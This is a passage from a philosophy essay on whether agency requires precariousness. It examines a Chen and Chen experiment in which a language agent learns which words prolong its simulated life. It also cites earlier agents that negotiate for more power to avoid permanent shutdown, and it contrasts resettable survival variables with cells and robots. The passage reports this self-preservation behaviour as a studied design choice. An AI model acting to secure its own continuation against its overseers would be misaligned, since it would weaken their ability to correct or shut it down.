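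The conditions also differed in the agent's goal. When damage accumulated, the agent chose the action it expected to prolong its life most. In the other two conditions, it pursued an external score that rewarded protection and subtracted a penalty for each action. Its choices depended slightly more on its health when it was mortal, but the different goal may explain this. A cleaner test would keep the goal the same and restore the agent's health without telling it. Its decisions depend only on its present health, the request and its past experience, so at any given level of health it would presumably choose as a mortal agent would.

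A program can thus learn which words will prolong a simulated life. Chen and Chen interpret this as "synthetic linguistic agency", which they define as having a body, taking part in an exchange, and being precarious. By the same definition, they credit six earlier systems with such agency, including language agents that lose power each turn, can negotiate for more, and shut down permanently at zero. Since precariousness is part of the definition, none of this can show that agency requires it. Chen and Chen acknowledge that they tested only one configuration with scripted partners, and that their agent doesn't produce and maintain itself as an organism does.

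### Dying for a cause

A person who runs into a burning house to rescue a stranger's child and dies there has certainly acted. On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, hearing the child's cries had negative value for the rescuer, because someone who heard nothing would have stayed outside and lived. Information also has negative value for the mutant cell that swims away from food.

The rescuer's knowledge might have a positive value if we applied the measure to the family or the town instead, but the rescuer was the one who decided to go in. Human goals also extend well beyond a single life. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) gives the example of people working to stabilise food prices over the coming century, who can care whether they succeed even though they won't be there to benefit.

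Enactivists can answer that they never required every action to promote survival. Smoking doesn't promote it, for example, and people also adopt standards from their society. On this view, a system must be precarious to be an agent, but an agent can act for reasons other than survival, including reasons to die.

That is a better theory, but it loses some of its original support. Premise 3 was plausible because survival seemed to explain why success would matter to a system. If the rescue mattered to the rescuer for some other reason, it is less clear why only something that can die could have such reasons. A rescuer who had become unable to die or suffer injury the day before could still hear the child, go into the house and fail to get there in time.

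One could reply that the rescuer has such concerns only because they grew up vulnerable. This may be true of people, and it would explain why precariousness mattered in the past. But then the requirement would concern how an agent acquired its goals, not whether it could now cease to exist.

### A survival variable that a programmer can reset

In most simulations, an agent dies when a number reaches a limit, and a programmer can restore the number. Chen and Chen's agent dies permanently within each run, but the researchers could start several runs with different futures from the same saved agent, so its death seems less serious than a cell's.

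However, the fact that a system can be restored doesn't show that it has nothing at stake. Suppose a hospital could restore people from a complete copy made the night before, and a climber didn't know this. The climber would still choose each hold to avoid falling. It is hard to see how equipment in a distant hospital could make the climb something that merely happened, rather than something the climber did.

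Another weakness of the resettable number is that the program often doesn't need it. In Chen and Chen's third condition, the agent's health stopped changing, but the agent kept speaking, learning and earning its outside score. Its mortality was a separate rule, which the researchers could remove while almost everything else kept working. Nobody can do this to a cell, because the energy that keeps it alive also drives the reactions it consists of, and those reactions stop when the energy runs out.

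A physical robot could be more like the cell in this respect. If its battery powers the processor that controls its movements, the robot will stop if it fails to reach a charger, without any extra rule. If its memory needs constant power, running out of charge will also erase what it has learned. Chen and Chen propose moving their agent into a physical body that wears irreversibly, so its losses would also be physical rather than only numbers in a program.

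Suppose two such robots are identical, except that an engineer secretly copies one robot's memory to an office computer every night. Both search for the charger and change their route when someone blocks the corridor. Only the robot without a copy can permanently lose what it has learned. If agency required that kind of precariousness, only that robot would have agency, even though the two would differ only by a file that neither can detect.

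An enactivist can avoid this result by saying that neither robot acts, because neither produces and repairs its own parts. But on that view, the missing condition is self-production, and giving the robots more to lose wouldn't meet it.
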